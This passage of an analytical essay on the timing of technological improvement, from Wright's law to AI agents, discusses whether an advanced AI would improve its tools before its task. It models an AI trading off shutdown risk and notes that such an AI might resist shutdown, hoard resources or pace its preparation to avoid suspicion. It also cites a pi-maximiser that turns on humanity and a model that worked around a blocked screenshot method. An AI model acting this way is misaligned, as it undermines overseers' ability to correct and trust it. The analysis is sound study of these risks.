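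The day-by-day rule becomes useful again if the breakthrough could come on any day. Suppose the owner thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a fivefold gain is possible and that, if it is, each day of research has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. Finding it saves 80 days, so another day of research is worthwhile as long as the owner's confidence that the gain exists is above 25 per cent. Each failure lowers that confidence. After 49 days without success, it falls below 25 per cent, and the owner should start the job with the old method. The firm in Balcer and Lippman's model behaves similarly when it buys a machine it once rejected.

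### Sharing the same computers

Research and the job may both need the same computers. If the owner can divide the computers freely between them, and the improvement depends only on the total computing spent on research, the research should come first, because it speeds up only the work done after it.

In the 100-day job, speed rises by a tenth for each full day of computing spent on research. If half the computers do research and half work on the job for 44 days, they complete the same 22 days' worth of research as before. The job then finishes on about day 61, eight days later than if the research had come first, because the computers did much of the early work with slower methods.

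Research often can't use all the computers, because a team may have to see the result of one experiment before it can design the next. If research goes at the same daily pace with only a fifth of the computers, the other four-fifths should start on the job at once and adopt each improvement as it comes. The research should then continue for about 32 days instead of 22, and the job finishes on about day 40.

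The research continues for longer because a day of it now takes up only a fifth of a day's computing. That day is worthwhile as long as it shortens the remaining job by more than a fifth of a day. Near the end of the job, the research should still stop, because too little work is left for an improvement to save that much time.

### Learning by doing

Sometimes doing the job is what improves the technology. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that aeroplanes became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the usual form of the relationship, now known as Wright's law:

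cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−α)

Each doubling of total output lowers the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−α), which economists call the learning rate. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) uses 20 per cent, the rate for Wright's aeroplanes, which makes α about 0.32.

Suppose the time needed to build an aeroplane falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles. If the first takes 100 days, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the 16th 41. A workshop that builds them one after another finishes all 16 in 892 days, compared with 1,600 if each took 100 days. If the workshop waits a year before starting, it learns nothing in the meantime and finishes a year later.

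Producers learn the most from the first few units they make. *FTT:Power* (2012), which describes a model of the electricity industry, points out that the same number of extra sales lowers the cost of a new technology more than that of a mature one. A workshop that has built one aeroplane doubles its total output by building one more, while a workshop that has built 1,000 must build another 1,000 to double its total.

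Wright's law is easy to confuse with progress that comes from time alone. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) compares it with a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with the date, and notes that the two may be compatible. If total output grows by 40 per cent a year and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year. Old price lists alone therefore can't show whether time or production was responsible. The difference matters little to a single small buyer, but it matters to a government or a very large customer because, if production is responsible, their waiting slows the fall in cost they are waiting for.

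The fit between cost and output can also exaggerate learning by doing, because research budgets often grow alongside production. *Applying endogenous learning models* warns that a curve based on production alone attributes the effects of research to production. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that learning may be local or global. Battery packs get cheaper largely through innovation and better manufacturing, wherever people install them. A country that installs few batteries can therefore still benefit from other countries' progress, but it can't gain local installation experience from them.

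Many jobs improve through both research and practice. Suppose the owner of the 100-day job has the same research options as in the table, and each day of work also makes later work 1 per cent faster. A day of research now has to save more than the day's work it replaces, because that work would also have sped up later work. The best amount of research falls from about 22 days to 17, and the job finishes on about day 48.

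### When starting early is part of improving

Some faults appear only in use. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), Rosenberg gives the example of metal fatigue in aeroplanes. He also quotes a history of Bell Laboratories, whose engineers underestimated how hard it would be to program electronic telephone exchanges for everything callers might do. More months in the laboratory would not have made the exchanges ready, because the engineers could smooth out the faults only by letting the system handle real calls.

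The early start should sometimes be small. Rosenberg cites William Hughes's study of electric power generation, where problems with a new design might not appear until a plant had run for a few years. Building many similar plants at once would not have produced that experience sooner, and would have repeated the same faults in all of them. Hughes thought the best number of pioneering units in the first two or three years was probably small, often between two and six. Wright's law leaves out this kind of learning because it is based only on the number of units built.

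Starting early is therefore a way of improving if people learn something from the job that they can't learn from cheaper tests, and learn it before most of the work is done. Early work may also supply resources for the rest, as nearby stars can for settlers, or show that the project isn't worth finishing. An early start that does none of these things still makes a long locked-in job finish later.

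A starship crew can't replace its engines after launch, but engineers at home can learn from how those engines perform. One of Kennedy's readers argued that the best long-term test of an interstellar drive would be to send it into interstellar space. If an early probe brought all later progress forward by ten years, Kennedy's settlers could leave and arrive ten years sooner, even though they would overtake the probe on the way. The test's value depends on how soon faults appear. Engineers could correct a fault that appeared after 20 years of flight, but one that took 700 years would appear too late to help a crew due to leave in year 638.

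## Whether an advanced AI would improve its technology first

Nick Bostrom argues that better technology is a convergent instrumental goal, which implies that an advanced AI would seek it. His argument does not show how long the AI would do so before starting its main task.

### Bostrom's case for better technology

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes technological perfection as the search for more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever an agent values. A program might want algorithms that let it think faster on the same hardware. An agent that had to build something would want faster, more reliable methods that used less material and energy. Bostrom makes the same case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

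He avoids the word "drive" for goals of this kind because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to. An AI would likewise improve its technology only if that served something else it wanted.

Whether an advanced AI would improve its technology first depends on the resources and effort needed to obtain the new technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what the AI already has. An improvement for one agent may also harm another. Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose them because the looms would make their skills obsolete.

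In Bostrom's clearest case, a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals or opposition, which he calls a "singleton", would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world, probably including self-replicating spacecraft. It might still leave some technologies alone because it had no use for them, or because it discounted the future so heavily that they weren't worth developing. A world government might avoid inventing weapons that would make its own collapse more dangerous. Bostrom says nobody yet fully understands the strategic complications for agents with rivals.

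In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to make it because he cares more about the time it would take. A wait calculation measures that time, so it can help show when an AI should pursue better technology and when it should get on with the task.

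### Five premises

The case for improving first depends on five premises:

1. The task is long compared with the time in which the technology improves.
2. The AI can make the improvement itself, or wait for others to make it.
3. The AI will still be running, and still in control of the task, when the improvement is ready.
4. It cares more about the final result than about early partial results.
5. The technology is still far from the best it could be.

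#### The length of the task

Gallow imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to develop advanced technology, you would wait longer. Better technology can't save more time than the job would take with existing technology. If the trip takes half an hour, an hour of research delays the milk even if it makes delivery instantaneous. Many tasks people give an AI are short jobs like this.

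But one improvement may speed up many short jobs. An AI that fetches milk every day for ten years will spend about 1,825 hours on the trips. A week of research that shortened each trip by a tenth would save about 182 hours, slightly more than the 168 hours the research took. If the AI did the research between deliveries, it wouldn't delay any of them. So the first premise can be true of an AI that only does small tasks, if it expects to do many of them and can use the same tools each time.

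#### Making the improvement

Research takes time and may fail. A common reply is that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about what the AI wants.

That answer works for some drawbacks of improving first, but it is less convincing for the time required. A more capable AI needs less time for the same research, whatever its goals, but it also needs less time for the task. For the earlier 100-day job, an AI twice as fast at both would spend 11 days on improvement instead of 22 and 16 on the work instead of 31, so it would divide its time in the same proportion. Greater intelligence strengthens the case for improving first only if it speeds up the research more than the task.

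Some improvements also depend on factories, experiments or other people's inventions, which even a very intelligent AI may be unable to speed up. Keeping an ability can also use more resources than the ability is worth. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

#### Shutdown and replacement

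Suppose an AI can make one unit of something a day, and each day it spends on improvement adds a tenth of a unit to its daily output. It wants to make as many units as possible, but every day there is the same chance, h, that somebody will shut it down for good. The units it has already made still count.

After s days of improvement, the AI can make 1 + s/10 units a day. Another day of improvement raises that output by a fraction 0.1/(1 + s/10), but carries a chance h that it never makes anything. The two balance when

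best period of improvement = 1/h − 10

Here 1/h is the average number of days until shutdown.

| Average time until shutdown (days) | Best period of improvement (days) | Chance of shutdown before it makes anything | Expected output compared with starting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | the same |
| 20 | 10 | 39% | 1.2 times |
| 30 | 20 | 49% | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 90 | 59% | 4.1 times |
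| 1,000 | 990 | 63% | 37 times |

An AI that expects to last only ten days should start work at once, because it would probably not survive long enough to benefit from better tools. One that expects to last 100 days should spend the first 90 improving its tools, even though it will probably not last long enough to make anything. The wait is still worthwhile because the AI has a small chance of working at high speed for a very long time. If it knew that somebody would shut it down on exactly day 100, it would not have that chance and should stop improving its tools after 45 days.

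The risk of shutdown has less effect on the best starting date when an unfinished job is worth nothing. In that case, if the risk is the same during the wait and the work, the best date doesn't change, as with the cancelled projects considered earlier. The AI should start earlier if people are more likely to switch off a system that is still preparing than one in the middle of useful work.

Being replaced matters to an AI only if its successor has different goals. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself and move between machines, so a program's own survival may matter little to it as long as something continues to pursue its goals. An AI that expects a faster successor with the same goals can leave a long job to it, much as an astronomer waits for a faster computer. A successor with different goals would use the improved tools for its own purposes. An AI that expects one has a reason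 to make things before it is replaced, because they might remain afterward.

An AI could try to prevent its own shutdown. Bostrom lists self-preservation as another convergent instrumental goal, and an AI that would benefit from a long wait has more reason than most to pursue it. But if people are watching closely and respond to resistance by switching the system off, the AI may be better off accepting a moderate risk of shutdown and starting its task sooner.

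The AI also has to consider whether it will still want the task done after the wait. Bostrom thinks agents have a reason to preserve their goals, because an agent that keeps a goal is more likely to achieve it. Gallow also finds that rational agents tend to preserve their desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects this idea, arguing that an agent doesn't make a mistake about means merely by giving up a goal. If that is right, an AI that plans a long wait can't count on rationality alone to keep its later self committed to the plan. The chance that it will change its mind then has much the same effect as the chance that it will be replaced.

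Even if rivals don't shut an AI down, they can take the task out of its control. Bostrom notes that competitors may already have taken every resource within reach of an agent that starts late.

#### Early results

An AI may prefer to get results sooner. If it values each unit 1 per cent less for every day it has to wait, it should spend 90 days on improvement, just as an AI with a 1 per cent daily chance of shutdown should. If it values each unit 10 per cent less per day, it should start at once.

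Even a strong preference for earlier benefits does not permanently rule out investment. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future and could send out another space probe 100 million years from now. Discounting shrinks the present value of both the probe's gains and the resources needed to launch it by the same factor, apart from a constant. The decision therefore depends on the delay between investing in an improvement and benefiting from it, so an impatient AI would still make improvements that bring benefits quickly.

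Gallow, however, raises the possibility that an AI that most wants to calculate digits of pi would not want to take time away from calculating. "Calculating pi" could easily describe either of two goals. Building a faster computer first makes sense if the AI wants to end up with as many digits as possible, but not if it wants to spend its time calculating.

He asks what an AI with randomly chosen desires would do, giving goals about the process as much weight as goals about the outcome. If the AI has only two options, such as improving first or acting now, he finds that each is equally likely to be better. With more options, he finds no general bias towards technology. He does find a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which may count against self-improvement, because an AI can't be sure what it will choose once it is more intelligent. He also finds a bias towards choices that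 lead to more choices later, which is some reason to postpone anything irreversible.

The even odds depend on the assumption that the AI's desires are chosen at random. Gallow acknowledges that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this possibility aside. If training mainly produces goals about results, the fourth premise is more plausible than his calculation suggests. But those results will often have deadlines, and a close deadline favours starting soon.

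#### The limits of the technology

*When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells a story about the Boeing 747. When Boeing designed the plane in the 1960s, aircraft had been getting faster for decades, and the company's main project was a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. Faster aircraft were possible, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the extra cost and noise.

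Raffel wonders whether language models will follow the same course. A model that can solve open problems in mathematics may be no better than an older one at suggesting a taco recipe. A technology can therefore be good enough for a particular job long before it reaches any physical limit.

An improvement that isn't worth making for a short job can be worth making for a longer one, but the time the AI can save still depends on how much faster its methods can get. If the best possible methods are only 10 per cent faster than those it already has, improvement can save no more than 66 days on a two-year job, even if the research takes no time.

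### Three different AIs

An AI with a two-hour task should first write a program that doubles its speed if it can do so in ten minutes, because it will then finish after 70 minutes. It should not begin a day of research. Nor should it wait for better computers, since the 26-month threshold for waiting under Moore's law is more than 9,000 times as long as the task. The first premise is therefore enough to show that this AI should act now, apart from building a few quick tools.

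Whether an AI with a two-year research project would improve its technology first depends on the second premise, in particular on how quickly it can improve its methods. The length of the project doesn't settle the question. In the table, each day of improvement adds a fixed percentage of the original speed.

| Speed gained per day of improvement | Best period of improvement (days) | Length of the project after that (days) | Finish (day) |
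|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 730 | 730 |
| 0.5% | 182 | 382 | 564 |
| 1% | 170 | 270 | 440 |
| 5% | 101 | 121 | 222 |

If a day of improvement adds less than about 0.14 per cent, the AI should start the project at once. Above that rate it should improve first, but never for more than a quarter of the project's original length, which is about six months. If improvement is very fast, the AI should spend less time preparing because the project soon becomes short. The table also assumes that the AI can't improve its methods during the project. If it can, it should begin with any work that doesn't depend on the new tools, especially work that shows which tools it will need.

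The third AI wants as much as possible of something, so its task never ends and the first premise is always true. If it is confident of staying in control and doesn't mind when it gets results, it should spend a very long time improving its technology. Whether it should wait depends on the third premise, because an AI that expects its operators to shut it down next week should start making things now. The fifth premise determines when it stops improving its technology. If there were no danger, no discounting and no limit to the technology, the AI would have no best time to stop, like the owner of the wine that improves forever.

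An AI that improved its technology first might still interfere with people while it waited. Bostrom expects a singleton with almost any goal to gather resources, because it can use them for more computing and better defences. Armstrong likewise advises expanding early during a long wait, by settling nearby stars while developing ships for distant galaxies. An AI could therefore take over much land, energy and machinery before it began its main task.

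A limited goal doesn't guarantee limited activity either. Bostrom describes an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could make them at once with an ordinary machine, then keep gathering resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specifications. Each test would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would continue testing as long as it had nothing better to do. This AI would do its task first and improve its technology afterwards.

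### Telling a waiting AI from a modest one

The AI with the research project and the one with unlimited aims might both spend their first few months writing better algorithms, testing new methods and asking for more computers. The one with unlimited aims might also cooperate with people because they could still shut it down.

Bostrom gives the example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates while cooperation produces the most digits. If its situation changes so that it expects to calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour changes immediately, even though its goal is the same.

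Good behaviour during the wait is therefore weak evidence of modest aims. Suppose observers think the two kinds of AI are equally likely, and that either would certainly behave well for the first year. After a year of good behaviour, they should still think so. They learn something only from situations where the two would act differently.

The amount of preparation may be more informative. An AI that asks for a month of research before a two-hour job either expects to use the results elsewhere or has made a mistake. Someone who knows the length of a task and the rate of improvement can estimate how much preparation is reasonable and ask about anything beyond that. But the AI may have an innocent reason to prepare for many future tasks, as with the daily milk deliveries, and a capable AI that wanted to avoid suspicion could keep its preparation in proportion to the task.

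### A two-line fix and other evidence

In June 2026, Simon Willison noticed an unwanted scrollbar in a program he was writing. He gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 a screenshot and a one-line request to look for the cause, then left his computer. The model's response was far more elaborate than he expected. Willison (2026) reconstructed it afterwards in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*.

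The model wrote web pages to reproduce the fault and tried them in several browsers. When the computer blocked one way of finding a browser window to screenshot, the model devised another. It added code to the program to simulate a key press and open the faulty dialog box. It also built a small web server to record measurements from the page. A safety restriction then switched the session to an older model, Claude Opus, which used the same methods to finish the job. The fix was two lines long, and the session would have cost about $12 at list prices.

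Raffel calls this a custom debugging framework and suggests that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. That seems reasonable as a judgment about cost, but most of the work was finding which two lines to change, so the job was bigger than the short fix suggests. The tools helped the model find the cause and check the solution. Willison also had Opus write a report on the methods, with code others could run, that could help with later jobs. Nobody tried the same job without the tools, so it's unclear whether building them saved time.

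*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) comes closer to testing the choice, using a simulated labour market. In each of 100 rounds, language models either bid for paid work or gave up that round's bidding to train a skill. Each training session closed a tenth of the remaining gap between the agent's skill and perfect skill, so ten sessions in one skill would close about 65 per cent of the original gap.

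| Model | Rounds spent training | Share of the market | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 3.7% | $212 |
| GPT-5 | 1.9% | 14.2% | $703 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.9% | 15.0% | $727 |
| GLM-4.5 | 5.6% | 13.0% | $649 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 6.0% | 9.9% | $458 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.9% | 12.7% | $587 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.0% | 9.6% | $443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 10.9% | $494 |

The models spent most rounds looking for immediate income, and the two most successful hardly trained at all. This doesn't mean that the others trained too much, since GPT-OSS-120B won work mainly by offering very low prices, and clients paid a fixed fee however well an agent did the job. The models trained more when Chiu and colleagues tied pay to quality, and less when they published the winning prices, which increased competition on price. The models therefore adjusted their training to the rewards, but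 the comparison doesn't show how close they came to the best amount of training, or whether they trained early enough.

No published experiment appears to measure directly whether a model chooses the right time to stop improving its tools and start a long task. A suitable test would offer the same optional tool-building period before jobs of different lengths. A model that timed its work well would skip the tools for short jobs and start building them at roughly the job length where they save more time than they take to build.

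Strategy and management games provide indirect evidence. In the bargaining game in *SidConArena* (2026), players should acquire productive assets early and turn their output into points later. Language models often made sensible individual trades but failed to invest early, so their final scores were weak. *CEO-Bench* (2026) presents a similar problem with a simulated company whose large investments pay back only much later.

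*FM-Bench* (2026) had 15 models each run a football club for 20 simulated years. The higher-scoring models kept their money invested and cut back on slow investments as the end approached. An agent with a known deadline should do this, since a late improvement has little time to produce benefits. Investing this way may have been only one of several reasons for their higher scores.

Models can recognise a delayed effect and still fail to act on it. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, put 16 models in charge of buying for a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. Only three made more profit on average than a simple fixed rule. A closer study of nine models found 136 cases in which a model wrote down its own forecast of demand. In 107 of them, the model stocked less than 60 per cent of the amount it had forecast.

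The models did even worse when the harm took weeks to appear. Failed deliveries led customers to reduce their later orders, but the models recorded this connection in only 69 of 323 simulated quarters. They also protected all their customers from further shortages within three days in just 12 of those quarters. Bansal and colleagues did not test a choice between research and action, but their results suggest that a model could correctly explain why it should invest first and then continue acting as it had before.

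Training may change this. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) compared pairs of positions in eight strategy games and found that the position with the higher score led to the worse outcome in 8 to 68 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. Rewarding the current score can therefore train a model to prefer early results that harm its later prospects. The researchers instead trained agents to play Freeciv, an empire-building game, with a reward based on how saved positions developed when replayed. In the middle of the game, when the current score was often misleading, these agents improved 77 per cent more than agents trained with the best alternative, which rewarded only the final result.
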